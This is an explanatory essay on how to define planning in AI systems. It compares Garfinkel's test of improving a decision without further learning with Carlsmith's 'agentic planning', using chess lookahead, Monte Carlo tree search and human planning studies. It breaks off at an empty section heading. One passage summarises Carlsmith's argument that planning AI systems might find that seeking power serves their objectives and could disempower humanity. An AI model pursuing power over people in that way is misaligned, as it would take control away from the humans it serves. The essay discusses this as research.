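# Planning as improving a decision without further learning: the chess criterion and which AI systems meet it

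## Background: policies, learning and looking ahead

Planning means choosing what to do by first working out what the options would lead to. People plan when they compare routes across a city or think through a chess move, and programmers have written planning into machines since the first chess and checkers programs of the 1950s. The planning in those programs can be found by reading their instructions. Modern AI systems consist largely of neural networks, which contain numbers set by training instead of such instructions, and researchers disagree about which of these systems plan and how to tell. In the 2021 comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel proposed testing whether a system can improve a decision without learning anything further. Applying that test requires a clear idea of what a system has learned, where the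 results of that learning are stored, and what else could improve a decision.

### Policies

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A simple thermostat's policy is to turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. In chess, the observation is the position on the board and the action is a move. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, called such a rule a strategy and described two very poor ones. One numbers the legal moves and always plays the first on the list. The other picks a legal move at random. A random rule is still a policy because it gives each possible move a definite probability.

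Two machines can follow the same policy but compute it in very different ways. Shannon described two ways for a machine to play perfect chess, both impractical. It could store a dictionary of the correct move for every possible position, roughly 10⁴³ of them. Or it could store only the rules and, at each turn, follow every line of play to the end of the game and work backward from the results. A typical position has about 30 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 40 moves a side, so the second machine would have to follow about 10¹²⁰ lines from the opening position. At a million lines a second, its first move would take more than 10⁹⁰ years. With unlimited memory and time, though, the two machines could play identical games, and an opponent who saw only the moves could not tell which one was calculating.

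### Weights, training and use

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. Suppose a unit receives the numbers 2 and 3, has the weights 0.5 and −1, and replaces any negative total with zero. The total is 1 − 3 = −2, so the unit passes on 0. If the second weight were 0.1 instead, the unit would pass on 1.3. Large networks have billions of weights. The weights and the wiring together determine the network's output for any input, so when a network chooses actions, its weights largely fix its policy.

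Training sets a network's weights. The procedure feeds the network an input, compares the output with a target, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) describes the standard method, backpropagation, which calculates how the weights in each layer should change. For a chess network, the target might be the move that a strong player made in the same position. In reinforcement learning, there is no correct move to copy. The network plays and receives a reward, such as +1 for a win, and the procedure makes the moves that led to reward more likely. Either way, the weights store what the network has learned through a very large number of small changes.

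After training, the developers put the network to use, and its weights normally stay fixed. A chess network could then lose ten thousand games in a row without its weights changing, and it would repeat its mistakes until someone trained it again.

How much computation a network can do on one input depends on its architecture. A feedforward network computes its output in a single run from the first layer to the last, called a forward pass. Its designers fix the number of layers in advance, so it performs the same number of steps for an obvious recapture as for a position that would occupy a grandmaster for an hour. Running the position through again repeats the same arithmetic. If the network gave one move a probability of 70% and another 30%, it will give the same probabilities the second time, although a new random draw may pick the other move.

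A recurrent network feeds its internal state back in as part of the input to its next step, so it can run with the same weights for as many steps as its users allow. Repeating a fixed rule can improve an answer. For example, one can estimate the square root of 2 by starting with a guess *x* and repeatedly replacing it with the average of *x* and 2/*x*. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422, while the true value is about 1.41421. Recurrence makes this kind of improvement possible but doesn't guarantee it, since a different rule might cycle forever or settle on a wrong value.

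### Models and lookahead

Here, a model of the world means something that predicts what an action leads to. A traveller can use a map and a timetable for this. In chess, the rules are a nearly complete model because they determine the next position from the current position and a move. They do not determine which move the opponent will choose, so a player must also make an assumption about that, usually that the opponent will find the best reply.

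Lookahead means using such a model before acting. The player imagines a possible action, predicts its result, considers what could follow, and compares the outcomes. Animals appear to do something similar with models learned from experience. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which rats first explore a maze freely and build a mental map of it. When a rat later pauses at a junction, activity in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, sweeps forward along the paths it could take, and these sweeps closely match where the rat then goes. Recordings from people include a slow simulation that takes about 800 milliseconds per step.

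Psychologists contrast this slow, "model-based" way of deciding with a faster, "model-free" way, which relies on how actions turned out in the same or similar situations before. The model-based way can find a good action in a situation the person has never met. Early results from a task with two successive choices suggested that people use a mixture of both, though Kuperwajs and colleagues note that later studies have raised doubts about how cleanly behaviour in the task separates them. AI researchers use the same terms. In model-free training, a system learns by trial and reward, without being given a model of its environment or a search procedure.

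The number of sequences to consider grows quickly with each step of lookahead. With *K* options at each of *N* steps there are *K*ᴺ sequences, so 30 options over three steps make 27,000. Except near the end of a game, a chess player has to stop short of the final result and judge the position reached by other means. Shannon proposed a rough count that subtracts Black's total from White's, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and small corrections for things like weak pawns and freedom of movement. He warned that the count means little in the middle of an exchange. When White's queen takes Black's, for example, the count rises by nine points even if Black is about to recapture.

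### Three candidate moves

Suppose the two sides have equal material and White is choosing between three moves using only the piece count. Taking a bishop with the queen gives +3. Taking a pawn with a bishop gives +1. A knight move that attacks both of Black's rooks gives 0 because it captures nothing. At first, taking the bishop looks best.

Now White looks two moves deeper, at Black's reply and at White's own answer to it.

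| White's move | First impression | After Black's best reply | After White's best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes bishop | +3 | −6 | −5 |
| Bishop takes pawn | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Knight attacks both rooks | 0 | 0 | +5 |

If the queen takes the bishop, a Black pawn takes the queen, and the score becomes 3 − 9 = −6. White can capture that pawn and get back to −5. White would keep the extra bishop if Black overlooked the recapture, but White has no reason to count on that. If White's bishop takes the pawn, the Black king takes the bishop, which makes the score 1 − 3 = −2, and White has nothing to capture in return. After the knight move, Black can save only one rook, so White takes the other and stands at +5. The knight move, which looked worst at first, is now the best of the three, so White plays it.

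In symbols, let *m* be White's move, *r* Black's reply, *a* White's answer, and *f* the piece count at the end. The value of a move is then

*V*(*m*) = min over *r* of max over *a* of *f*(*m*, *r*, *a*),

and White picks the *m* with the largest *V*. The minimum is there because Black chooses the reply, and the maximum because White chooses the answer. Shannon illustrated the procedure with an even smaller case that stops at the opponent's reply. White has three moves and Black has three replies to each; the worst replies leave White at +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the move worth +1.

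Looking further ahead could change the scores again. If a Black piece guards the second rook, Black will recapture, and the knight move's score will drop from +5 to +2, which is still the best of the three.

White has learned nothing new about chess or this opponent, and no piece has moved. White already knew the rules and the piece values, and assumed that Black replies well. The values −5, −2 and +5 followed from these and the position, just as 1,591 follows from 37 × 43 before anyone does the multiplication. White did use computation, though. The first impression took three piece counts, one per candidate. If White considers three replies to each candidate and three answers to each reply, the deeper look takes another 27.

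Learning would also have corrected the mistake, but by changing White's first impression of the move, the +3. White would take the bishop, lose the queen, and make similar mistakes in later games until capturing a guarded piece with the queen no longer looked attractive at first glance. This change requires real games and carries over to other positions, whereas lookahead corrected one decision and left the first impression unchanged. The same distinction applies to a program that scores positions with a neural network. Lookahead runs the network on more positions with its existing weights, while training changes the weights so that the network gives a different score for the same position.

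An early checkers program used both looking ahead and learning. Samuel described it in the *IBM Journal* in July 1959. Running on an IBM 704 computer, it looked at least three moves ahead in the opening, and further when captures were pending, up to a limit of 20. It scored the resulting positions, carried the scores back to the current position much as White did above, and usually took about 30 seconds per move. Samuel judged that it played a fairly interesting game "even without any learning". He then added learning, and reported that after 8 or 10 hours of machine play a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it.

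One of Samuel's learning methods also made use of the results of lookahead. The program saved positions from its games along with the scores that lookahead had given them. When a later three-move search reached a saved position, it used the stored score, which already reflected three moves of lookahead, so the search in effect looked six moves ahead. Lookahead that had originally improved one move in one game could therefore affect later games. Much later, Go programs such as AlphaGo combined trained networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates lookahead on promising lines.

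An argument about risk made it pressing to know which AI systems plan. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists three properties of the AI systems that could end up disempowering humanity: advanced capabilities, planning, and an accurate picture of what power over people would bring. Carlsmith reasoned that a system that models the effects of its actions may find that gaining power serves its objectives. Garfinkel reviewed a draft by answering *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a form from Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked. Garfinkel agreed that planning was important, but wanted to know what it consisted of and, if a system does or does not plan, "exactly what follows from that".

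## Garfinkel's criterion and Carlsmith's alternative

Garfinkel and Carlsmith argued about planning twice in 2021, first in Garfinkel's review and Carlsmith's replies to it, and then in public comments that December. Garfinkel's position was narrower in the second exchange. Much of the disagreement came from an unsettled question about what counts as part of a system's policy.

### The review

In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel said that pure reasoning can rarely settle whether a change to a policy would improve it, so evidence is needed. The direct way to get evidence is to try the policy in the real world and adjust it based on the results. The other way is to adjust it based on a simulation, meaning anything that predicts what would happen under different policies. Garfinkel added that a simulation can only predict well if it is based partly on past observation.

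He then described planning as a system updating its policy using a simulation that is in some sense internal to it. When AlphaGo simulates different sequences of moves before choosing one, people naturally call this planning. When the robot hand Dactyl practises on a simulated Rubik's cube, people say it is learning, because the simulator seems to lie outside it. Garfinkel did not think there was a firm line between the two cases.

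He drew a necessary condition for planning from this account. A system that plans must be able to improve at some tasks without learning from real experience. For example, if he had to leave at once to run errands, he might take an inefficient route, but with time to plan he would probably do better. Five stops can be visited in 120 orders, and comparing even a few of them on a mental map may turn up a shorter route.

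Carlsmith's draft mentioned, without endorsing it, a prediction that planning might emerge by default in any system that developers optimise hard enough. Garfinkel thought this was almost certainly wrong and gave feedforward networks as a counterexample. Such a network gets better only when learning changes its weights. He could not see how one with frozen weights could plan, however large it was and however long its developers had trained it. He was more open to the idea that recurrent networks could plan, since they can run for extra steps.

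Garfinkel thought that learning could in principle produce any policy that planning can produce, so such a network need not perform badly. A chess system will learn to protect its queen if it plays enough games, and with enough experience AlphaGo without its search could match the full program. Planning lets a system reach a given level of skill with much less learning. But if Garfinkel is right, strength of play alone cannot show whether a system plans.

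Carlsmith replied that he and Garfinkel were using different concepts. He found it strange to put so much weight on simulations changing a policy. He had in mind a process that determines what a system does in a particular case, even if its mapping from inputs to outputs stays the same. He thought a feedforward network with fixed weights could simulate the results of several actions and choose between them on that basis. He distinguished planning as a way of learning a policy from planning as something a policy can do. One of his examples was a system that lands on an unfamiliar planet and has to build a working car from whatever materials it finds there. He found it hard to see how the system could succeed without predicting the results of its actions, wherever its policy had come from. He also said he was not sure where Garfinkel drew the line around "the policy".

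### AlphaGo with and without search

In a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which Carlsmith published on 16 December 2021, Garfinkel wrote that the two still had not understood each other on planning. He asked readers to compare two deployed versions of AlphaGo. The full program runs Monte Carlo tree search before each move, while the other version plays directly from the network's output, without search. Garfinkel thought that only the full program simulates the consequences of different moves to reach a better decision. The version without search might still play as well as a person, but it would not be thinking ahead as a person does. If Carlsmith's concept of planning covered both versions, Garfinkel did not understand what it was meant to identify.

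Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, suggested that the network might be running simulations internally, and that a large enough network, trained for long enough, eventually would. Garfinkel answered with the chess example. A player first sees a move that looks obvious from what they have already learned, then can sit and imagine games they have not played and reach better and better decisions. AlphaGo without tree search, by contrast, returns whatever action or distribution over actions is "already baked into its policy". It has no simple parameter to adjust to give it more time to think.

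His argument can be written in four lines.

1. A system that plans can improve a decision without further learning.
2. A deployed feedforward network without search gives a fixed response to each input, however much time is available.
3. So the network cannot improve a decision without further learning.
4. So the network does not plan.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to deny either the claim about planners or the claim about networks. The claim about networks is hard to deny, since a second forward pass only repeats the first. Adding a procedure that runs the network on many imagined positions and compares the results would create a different system.

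The claim about planners is much easier to question. The chess player and the person with errands to run can plainly improve their decisions with more time, but these two examples do not show that every planner can. Someone with a rigid habit might picture how exactly two options would turn out before each choice, pick the better one and never reconsider. Extra time would not improve this person's decisions, yet most people would still say that the person had planned, if rather poorly.

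Garfinkel limited the claim in the same comment. He wrote that feedforward networks cannot plan under what he called a somewhat strict conception of planning. Under a somewhat loose conception, a network plans if a single forward pass carries out computations roughly equivalent to a tree search. He now found this conceivable, although he doubted that a network with few layers could do much of it.

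This was a concession, since in the review no amount of size or training would have made a feedforward network a planner. It also made the argument easier to defend but less interesting. In the strict sense, the claim about planners is true by definition, and the conclusion adds little to a description of how feedforward networks work. Kokotajlo or Carlsmith could accept all of it and still think that some frozen networks plan in the loose sense. Garfinkel seems to have been comfortable with that. He wrote that the question about feedforward networks probably had little practical importance, and that it interested him mainly as a way of distinguishing different conceptions of planning.

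Garfinkel offered his condition only as a "necessary" one in the review, and in the comments he called the ability to improve without additional learning one important characteristic of planners. The condition would not be sufficient, because the averaging rule for the square root of 2 gives a better answer the longer it runs, without learning, yet it doesn't consider actions or predict outcomes. A full definition of the strict sense therefore has to add that the improvement comes from simulation.

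His wording also became stricter between the two texts. In the review, the system had to improve at a task without *real* experience. A program could meet that condition by playing against itself in an internal simulator overnight and changing its weights. In the chess example, the player improves one decision, about the position in front of them, without any additional learning.

### A formal version

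Let *x* be the input, such as a chess position, let *b* be the search budget, and let *w* be the weights of any network that the system uses. Write *d*(*x*, *b*) for the decision that the system reaches with those weights. Let *Q*(*x*, *a*) be the quality of taking action *a* in situation *x*, for example the chance of going on to win. The expected quality at budget *b* is then

*q*(*b*) = E[*Q*(*x*, *d*(*x*, *b*))],

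where the average runs over the inputs that come up in some task and over any randomness in the system. The system plans in the strict sense at that task if all of the following hold:

- *w* stays fixed, and the system receives no new observations, while *b* varies;
- *q*(*b*) rises over some range of *b*;
- *q*(*b*) rises because the system simulates the outcomes of possible actions and uses them to choose.

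For a feedforward network without search, *d*(*x*, *b*) is the same for every *b*, so *q* is flat and the network fails.

The earlier example of White choosing between three moves shows what the definition measures. Let *b* be the number of turns White looks past each candidate move, and let a move's quality be its score from the deepest look.

| Budget *b* | Move White chooses | Quality of that move |
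|---|---|---|
| 0 | Queen takes bishop | −5 |
| 1 | Knight attacks both rooks | +5 |
| 2 | Knight attacks both rooks | +5 |

All of the improvement comes from considering Black's reply. Considering White's next move as well changes the scores but not the choice. This is why the definition refers to "some range" of budgets. A player who has already found the best move cannot find a better one, and a planner may think for a while and keep its original choice. In his review, Garfinkel counted as planning the case of a couch potato who considers going to the gym and decides to stay in. The definition uses an average because looking further ahead will sometimes replace a good move with a worse one, even for a player who usually gains from it.

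The simulation requirement excludes some machines that play better with more time. Suppose Shannon's dictionary of chess positions listed, for each position, a weak move to play after one second, a better move after ten seconds, and the best move after a minute. A machine that waits for the time allowed and plays the matching entry improves with *b*, and its memory never changes, but it only looks up moves. Someone who could only vary the time and watch the moves couldn't distinguish it from a program that searches. Improvement with a larger budget is therefore evidence of planning in the strict sense, but not proof that the machine simulates anything. The evidence is good when nobody has any reason to build such a dictionary.

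Programs whose results improve with running time were well known long before this exchange. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call them "anytime" algorithms and mention iterative deepening in game programs as a simple case. Such a program searches one move ahead, then two, then three, and keeps the best move so far in case time runs out. Garfinkel added the proposal that this property distinguishes systems that plan from those that do not.

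### Carlsmith's definition

Carlsmith defined "agentic planning" as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. His standard examples were of people travelling from New York to San Francisco, working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then doing it, and designing a component for a particle collider. In each example, people use a model of how actions lead to outcomes to pick actions whose outcomes rate well by some criteria. An AI system qualifies, whatever procedure it follows, if it does something close enough to this that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it plans.

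Carlsmith also listed many things he did not require. A planner need not have an explicitly represented objective function, maximise expected utility, or plan in all circumstances, and its parts need not be planners. It need not be able to learn while in use, so frozen weights do not disqualify a network. He did not assume that anyone could easily tell whether a system was planning.

He counted MuZero as a planner because it learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. He also included AlphaGo, its successor AlphaZero and, as far as he understood them, various self-driving cars. He excluded thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill because nothing in them uses a model to work towards the outcomes they cause. He was unsure about AlphaStar and the language model GPT-3. AlphaStar plays the strategy game StarCraft with complex, long-running strategies, but he could not say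 whether it represents the long-term consequences of its actions. GPT-3 might do something like planning when it produces text, but its outputs, like AlphaStar's play, need not reveal whether it does.

These examples partly answer Garfinkel's complaint that a thinner concept would not distinguish any systems from others, since Carlsmith's concept separates AlphaGo from a thermostat. But it doesn't settle whether AlphaStar and GPT-3 plan, and these are the kind of trained networks the two disagreed about. A researcher can start applying Garfinkel's criterion by changing a setting and measuring the results, whereas applying Carlsmith's requires finding out what happens inside the network.

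In the comments, Carlsmith gave a simpler version, which he said was closest to Garfinkel's loose sense. On this version, planning happens when something like simulations are running and the output depends on them, at least partly and "in the right way". He called the definition less than ideal, but it needs that last condition. Without it, a program would count as planning if it simulated a thousand games, counted how many milliseconds they took, and used the last digit of that number to pick a move, ignoring everything the simulations predicted.

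The version in the comments is also broader than the one in the report, because it does not require a system to have objectives or carry out its plans. Carlsmith had excluded systems that merely generate plans. If a user asks a model like GPT-3 for an excellent business plan and it writes one, the model has not engaged in agentic planning unless it chose that text to promote its own objectives.

Another difference is that Garfinkel's condition concerns what a system *can* do at a task, while Carlsmith's simpler version concerns what produced a particular output. Carlsmith later made this distinction himself in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, where he separated the capability for agentic planning from behaviour that planning actually drives. He pointed out that a language model could have the capability and still produce a given piece of text in some other way.

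For example, a chess program with a book of stored openings plays its first few moves from the book and searches once the book runs out. By Garfinkel's criterion, the program is a planner because it plays better with a larger search budget. By Carlsmith's, its twelfth move may be planned, but its first is not. Both descriptions are correct, and they conflict only if someone asks whether the program plans without specifying whether they mean the program as a whole or a particular move.

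### Giving the same input twice

Carlsmith took Garfinkel to mean that a system plans when its simulations leave its overall policy different and better. He suggested a test in which a system receives an input, runs its simulations, produces an output, and then receives the same input again. The test is whether the system could do better the second time because of the simulations it ran the first time. Carlsmith thought that planning in Garfinkel's sense apparently required this and that planning in his own sense did not. He called the two "Ben-planning" and "Joe-planning", and granted that people generally do both, since someone who thought about a problem yesterday is usually better placed to solve it today.

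This is a fair reading of the review, because Garfinkel described planning as updating a policy. If the policy is the whole mapping from inputs to outputs, then updating it changes the output for at least one input, and repeating that input would reveal the change.

Carlsmith's test does not fit the chess example, though. Suppose a Go program runs 1,000 simulations, plays a move and then deletes its search tree. The move it favours after 1,000 simulations is stronger on average than the one it favoured after 10. If it faces the same position the next day, it starts from nothing, runs another 1,000 simulations and does exactly as well as before. The program improves its decision by simulation, without learning, so it meets Garfinkel's criterion but fails Carlsmith's test.

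If the program instead saves the tree, then when the position comes up again it starts with 1,000 simulations already done and adds 1,000 more, so it plays about as well as if it had started with a budget of 2,000. This version passes Carlsmith's test, even though it chose its first move in exactly the same way as the version that deletes the tree. The test therefore detects whether a system *keeps* the results of its planning.

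Let *s* be whatever the system carries over from one decision to the next, with *s*₀ before the first presentation and *s*₁ after it. Garfinkel's criterion compares *d*(*x*, *b*, *s*₀) with *d*(*x*, *b*′, *s*₀), where *b*′ is a larger budget, while Carlsmith's test compares *d*(*x*, *b*, *s*₀) with *d*(*x*, *b*, *s*₁). A program that deletes everything has *s*₁ = *s*₀, so it shows no gain on the second presentation, however much it would gain from a larger budget.

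| System | Better with a larger budget? | Does the decision rest on simulated outcomes? | Better the second time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network without search | No | Its moves alone do not show this | No |
| Network with tree search, tree deleted | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network with tree search, tree saved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dictionary with better moves for longer times | Yes | No | No |

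Reinforcement learning researchers call the two sides of this distinction decision-time planning and background planning. Decision-time planning is computation aimed at the current situation, and programs typically discard its results after acting. Background planning uses simulated experience to improve a stored policy or stored value estimates before the program faces the situations they apply to. Samuel's checkers program mixed the two by saving the scores from its lookahead and using them in later games. Monte Carlo tree search is decision-time planning, though programs that use it often keep the branch below the move just played to help choose the next move, and discard the rest.

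Carlsmith's test picks out background planning and mixtures like Samuel's. Garfinkel's main example of a planner was AlphaGo running a tree search, and he set no condition on what it remembered afterwards. So he probably did not mean to require improvement on a repeated input, although his talk of updating a policy could be read that way.

His phrase makes sense if "the policy" means what the network would play without search. The search replaces that choice with a better one, but only for the current position and only until the program has moved. Carlsmith used the word for the system's complete mapping from inputs to outputs, including the search. In that sense, a search that the program deletes afterwards doesn't change the policy.

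### A sealed search budget

The double meaning of "policy" is also a problem for Garfinkel's own argument. Suppose a manufacturer builds a Go machine from a trained network and a tree search, fixes the search budget at 1,000 simulations and seals the case. The machine always maps a given position to the same move, or to the same distribution over moves if its search uses random numbers. Leaving it on for longer does not improve its answer, and the owner has no setting to adjust. Everything Garfinkel said against the network without search is also true of this machine, yet for every move it runs the kind of search he gave as his example of planning.

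In the notation above, fixing the budget gives a policy π_*b*(*x*) = *d*(*x*, *b*). The policy π₁₀₀₀ is as fixed as π₀, which plays the network's top-rated move without search. So a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs cannot explain why the network doesn't plan.

Russell and Subramanian separate an abstract *agent function*, which maps everything an agent has perceived so far to an action, from the *agent program* that computes it. The function can output a null action while the agent is still thinking. Suppose a Go machine has an adjustable budget and can perceive a "move now" signal. For a given position, its agent function gives one move if the signal comes after ten seconds and perhaps a stronger move if it comes after a minute. This single fixed function covers every budget. Even the most adjustable planner has such a function, so Garfinkel's claim that a response was already contained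 in a policy is true of planners too.

Garfinkel could appeal to the fact that the budget is adjustable, but both versions of this reply have problems. If somebody opened the case and raised the number from 1,000 to 10,000, the machine would play better. On the first version, π₁₀₀₀ counts as a planner because it belongs to a family of policies, π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on, whose members improve as *b* grows. But the network without search is π₀, so it would count as a planner too, and Garfinkel's contrast between the two AlphaGos would disappear. On the second version, a system plans only if somebody can actually change its budget. The manufacturer could then stop the machine from planning by sealing the case, which is also hard to believe because every calculation and every move would stay the same.

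A better answer is that tunability belongs to the program. The same instructions and weights produce π₁₀, π₁₀₀ and π₁₀₀₀, and the sealed machine runs those instructions. To reach its final move, it goes through a series of provisional choices, *d*(*x*, 1), *d*(*x*, 2) and so on up to *d*(*x*, 1000), which get better on average. This happens during every decision, whether or not anyone can extend the series. The network without search contains no such instructions, and someone would have to write a new program around it to give it a search. The errands example fits this reading too, because a person who has to leave immediately still has the ability to plan a route but lacks the time.

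Read this way, the strict sense is a claim about programs, and changing the budget is the usual way to test it. If the machine were sealed, a researcher would have to open it and record the provisional choices instead. Carlsmith had made a related point in the comments, where he said that whether a system has a single adjustable setting was, he thought, largely independent of the difference between his sense of planning and Garfinkel's. A system could plan in his own sense and have its search depth controlled by one number, while the relevant parameters of a system that planned in what he took to be Garfinkel's sense could be buried in a neural network that nobody understood.

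Someone still has to decide which parts make up the system. Garfinkel and Carlsmith both allowed that a whole can plan when its parts do not. Garfinkel's example was a fully automated corporation, which might reasonably count as planning even if none of the AI systems in it had much ability to plan. It is therefore consistent to say that AlphaGo plans and that the network inside it, taken alone, does not. But judging whether a network plans does not settle whether a product built around it does, and the people who add the search may not be the ones who trained the network.

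Recurrent networks are a harder case for the program reading. Suppose a network applies the same layers 30 times and then gives its answer. An engineer could write out an equivalent feedforward network, with 30 copies of those layers in a row, that performs the same multiplications in the same order. The recurrent network can be run for a 31st step. If extra steps improve its decisions, and do so by simulating outcomes, it plans in the strict sense. The feedforward network has no loop to extend, so it does not plan in that sense, even though it reached the same decision by the same arithmetic. Garfinkel could accept this result, because his criterion concerns what a system could do with more time, and the two networks differ in that respect. Someone who wants to know how the decision came about needs Carlsmith's sense, which must classify both networks the same way.

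## How much a larger search budget improves a move

Garfinkel's chess example assumes that people make better decisions when they think ahead for longer. The evidence from people is hard to interpret because an experimenter can give a player less time but cannot turn off only the player's lookahead, as one can in a program by changing a single setting.

### Thinking time in people

In the 1940s, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that this revealed no differences between stronger and weaker players. But when he asked players to memorise a position and set it up again, stronger players placed more pieces correctly. In 1973, Chase and Simon added scrambled and often illegal positions as a control. Players reconstructed the legal positions better, which led to the hypothesis that people store a position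 as a set of small familiar patterns, or chunks.

If chess skill were only recognition of this kind, a strong player's first impression would be nearly as good as their final choice. Experimenters tested this by putting players under time pressure, or by making them count backwards while they chose a move. Both should disrupt lookahead and leave recognition largely intact, and both affected experts more than novices. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) also lists five studies from 1995 to 2022 in which both experts and novices tended to make better moves when they had more time.

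Researchers still disagree about how much chess expertise depends on search and how much on recognition. Some studies found that experts search no differently from novices, while others found a difference. One compromise is that better search takes a player from novice to expert, and better recognition takes an expert to grandmaster. The two are hard to separate because recognition affects which moves a player simulates. If a player can immediately narrow 30 possible moves to three at each step, looking three steps ahead means following 27 lines instead of 27,000.

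Researchers have struggled to build models that accurately predict an individual's chess moves. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a simpler game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and try to get four in a row. Its model of a player scores a position by counting patterns on the board, then extends a tree of moves along the most promising line, overlooking some patterns at random as an inattentive person would. The team fitted the model to each person's moves and used it to estimate how far ahead that person was looking. The fitted models predicted about 41% of the moves not used in the fitting. They also partly predicted how long people took and where they looked, which is some evidence that people were searching a tree of moves.

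In one experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents over five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points. Elo ratings measure playing strength. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 90 points gives about 63%.

In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of the 90 points and fewer lapses of attention for 46. People also became slightly worse at weighing the patterns they saw, which took away about 7 points, and about 15 points are unexplained. The margin of error on each of the two main figures is 11 or 12 points, which is too large to conclude safely that attention matters more than planning. Still, deeper planning seems to account for a substantial part of the improvement, perhaps two fifths. Planning depth also grew with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version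 of the game. But all of these people were fairly new to the game, so the shares may be different for chess grandmasters.

This experiment also doesn't test Garfinkel's criterion, because these players looked further ahead as a result of practice, which is learning. Van Opheusden and colleagues varied only the time in another experiment, in which 30 other people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, picked at random for each game. They did not play any better with longer limits. Judging by the model, they looked further ahead but also overlooked more patterns, which seems to have cancelled out the benefit of the extra search.

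One null result from 30 people and a narrow range of times does not outweigh the chess studies. However, it shows that searching deeper does not always lead to better moves, which the criterion requires.

Outside the laboratory, players choose how long to think. Russek and colleagues analysed more than 12 million online chess games, using the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much a player would gain in each position by searching 15 moves deep instead of one. Players took longer where the gain was larger, and the relationship was closer for stronger players. Comparing quick moves with slow ones in ordinary games is therefore a misleading way to judge how much thinking helps, because people slow down when a position is difficult and may still get it wrong.

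Players also sometimes think for a long time when little is at stake. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) found that players rated 2000 or more in fast online games thought longest when the evaluation gap, a measure of how clearly the best move stands out, was around a tenth of a pawn. Choosing the worse of two moves that close in value loses almost nothing.

People also can't keep their equivalent of a network's weights fixed while they think. *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking* (Schut, Russek and colleagues) links the time players spend on moves to how much they learn, so thinking longer about a move may improve later games as well as that move.

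### How Monte Carlo tree search works

In a program, recognition and simulation can be separate parts. AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind described in 2017, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and returns two things. One is a probability for each possible move, called the prior, which serves as a first impression of what is worth considering. The other is a value, an estimate of who is going to win. Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree of positions by running many simulations, each of which has four steps:

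1. Select. Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score, then the opponent's reply with the highest score from the opponent's point of view, and so on until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expand. It adds that position to the tree.
3. Evaluate. It runs the network once on the new position to get a value and a set of priors for the moves available there.
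4. Back up. It returns along the path to the start. For each move on the path, it adds one to the number of visits and includes the new value in the move's average.

The score that guides the selection is

score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*T* / (1 + *N*(*a*)).

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average value of the simulations through move *a*, a running estimate of the move's quality. *P*(*a*) is the network's prior for the move, *N*(*a*) is the number of visits to it, and *T* is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant *c* sets how much the program explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term favours moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as a move is visited more.

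Suppose that in the earlier example, the network gives White's three candidate moves priors of 60% for taking the bishop with the queen, 30% for taking the pawn with the bishop, and 10% for the knight move that attacks both rooks. Values run from −1, a certain loss for White, to +1, a certain win. Let *c* be 1, and let *Q* be 0 for a move without visits. The table gives each move's score at the start of each simulation.

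| Simulation | Queen takes bishop | Bishop takes pawn | Knight attacks both rooks | Move followed | Value of the new position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Queen | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Queen | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.14 | Bishop | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.17 | Knight | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.60 | Knight | +0.6 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.62 | Knight | +0.5 |

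At the start *T* is 0, so all the scores are 0, and the program breaks the tie by following the move with the highest prior, which is the queen taking the bishop. The network values the resulting position at +0.4. The queen move's score is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.7, so the program follows it again. This time it also picks a reply for Black, which is the pawn taking the queen. The network values this new position at −0.8, and the average for the queen move falls to (0.4 − 0.8)/2 = −0.2.

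Now the bishop move has the highest score, but its value is disappointing too. The knight move gets its first visit in the fourth simulation, mostly because the other two moves have done badly. It turns out well, and the program keeps returning to it.

When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. After four simulations, the queen move has two visits and the others have one each, so White would still lose the queen. After five, the queen and knight moves are tied. After six, the knight move leads by three visits to two, and White plays it.

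The successor MuZero uses nearly the same formula. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replace *c* with a quantity that starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits, reaching about 1.29 after 800. They also note that this family of search methods is mathematically guaranteed to converge, with enough simulations, on the value of a position under best play by both sides. Because the guarantee applies only in the limit, it does not establish how much a program gains between its tenth simulation and its thousandth.

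### AlphaGo Zero without its search

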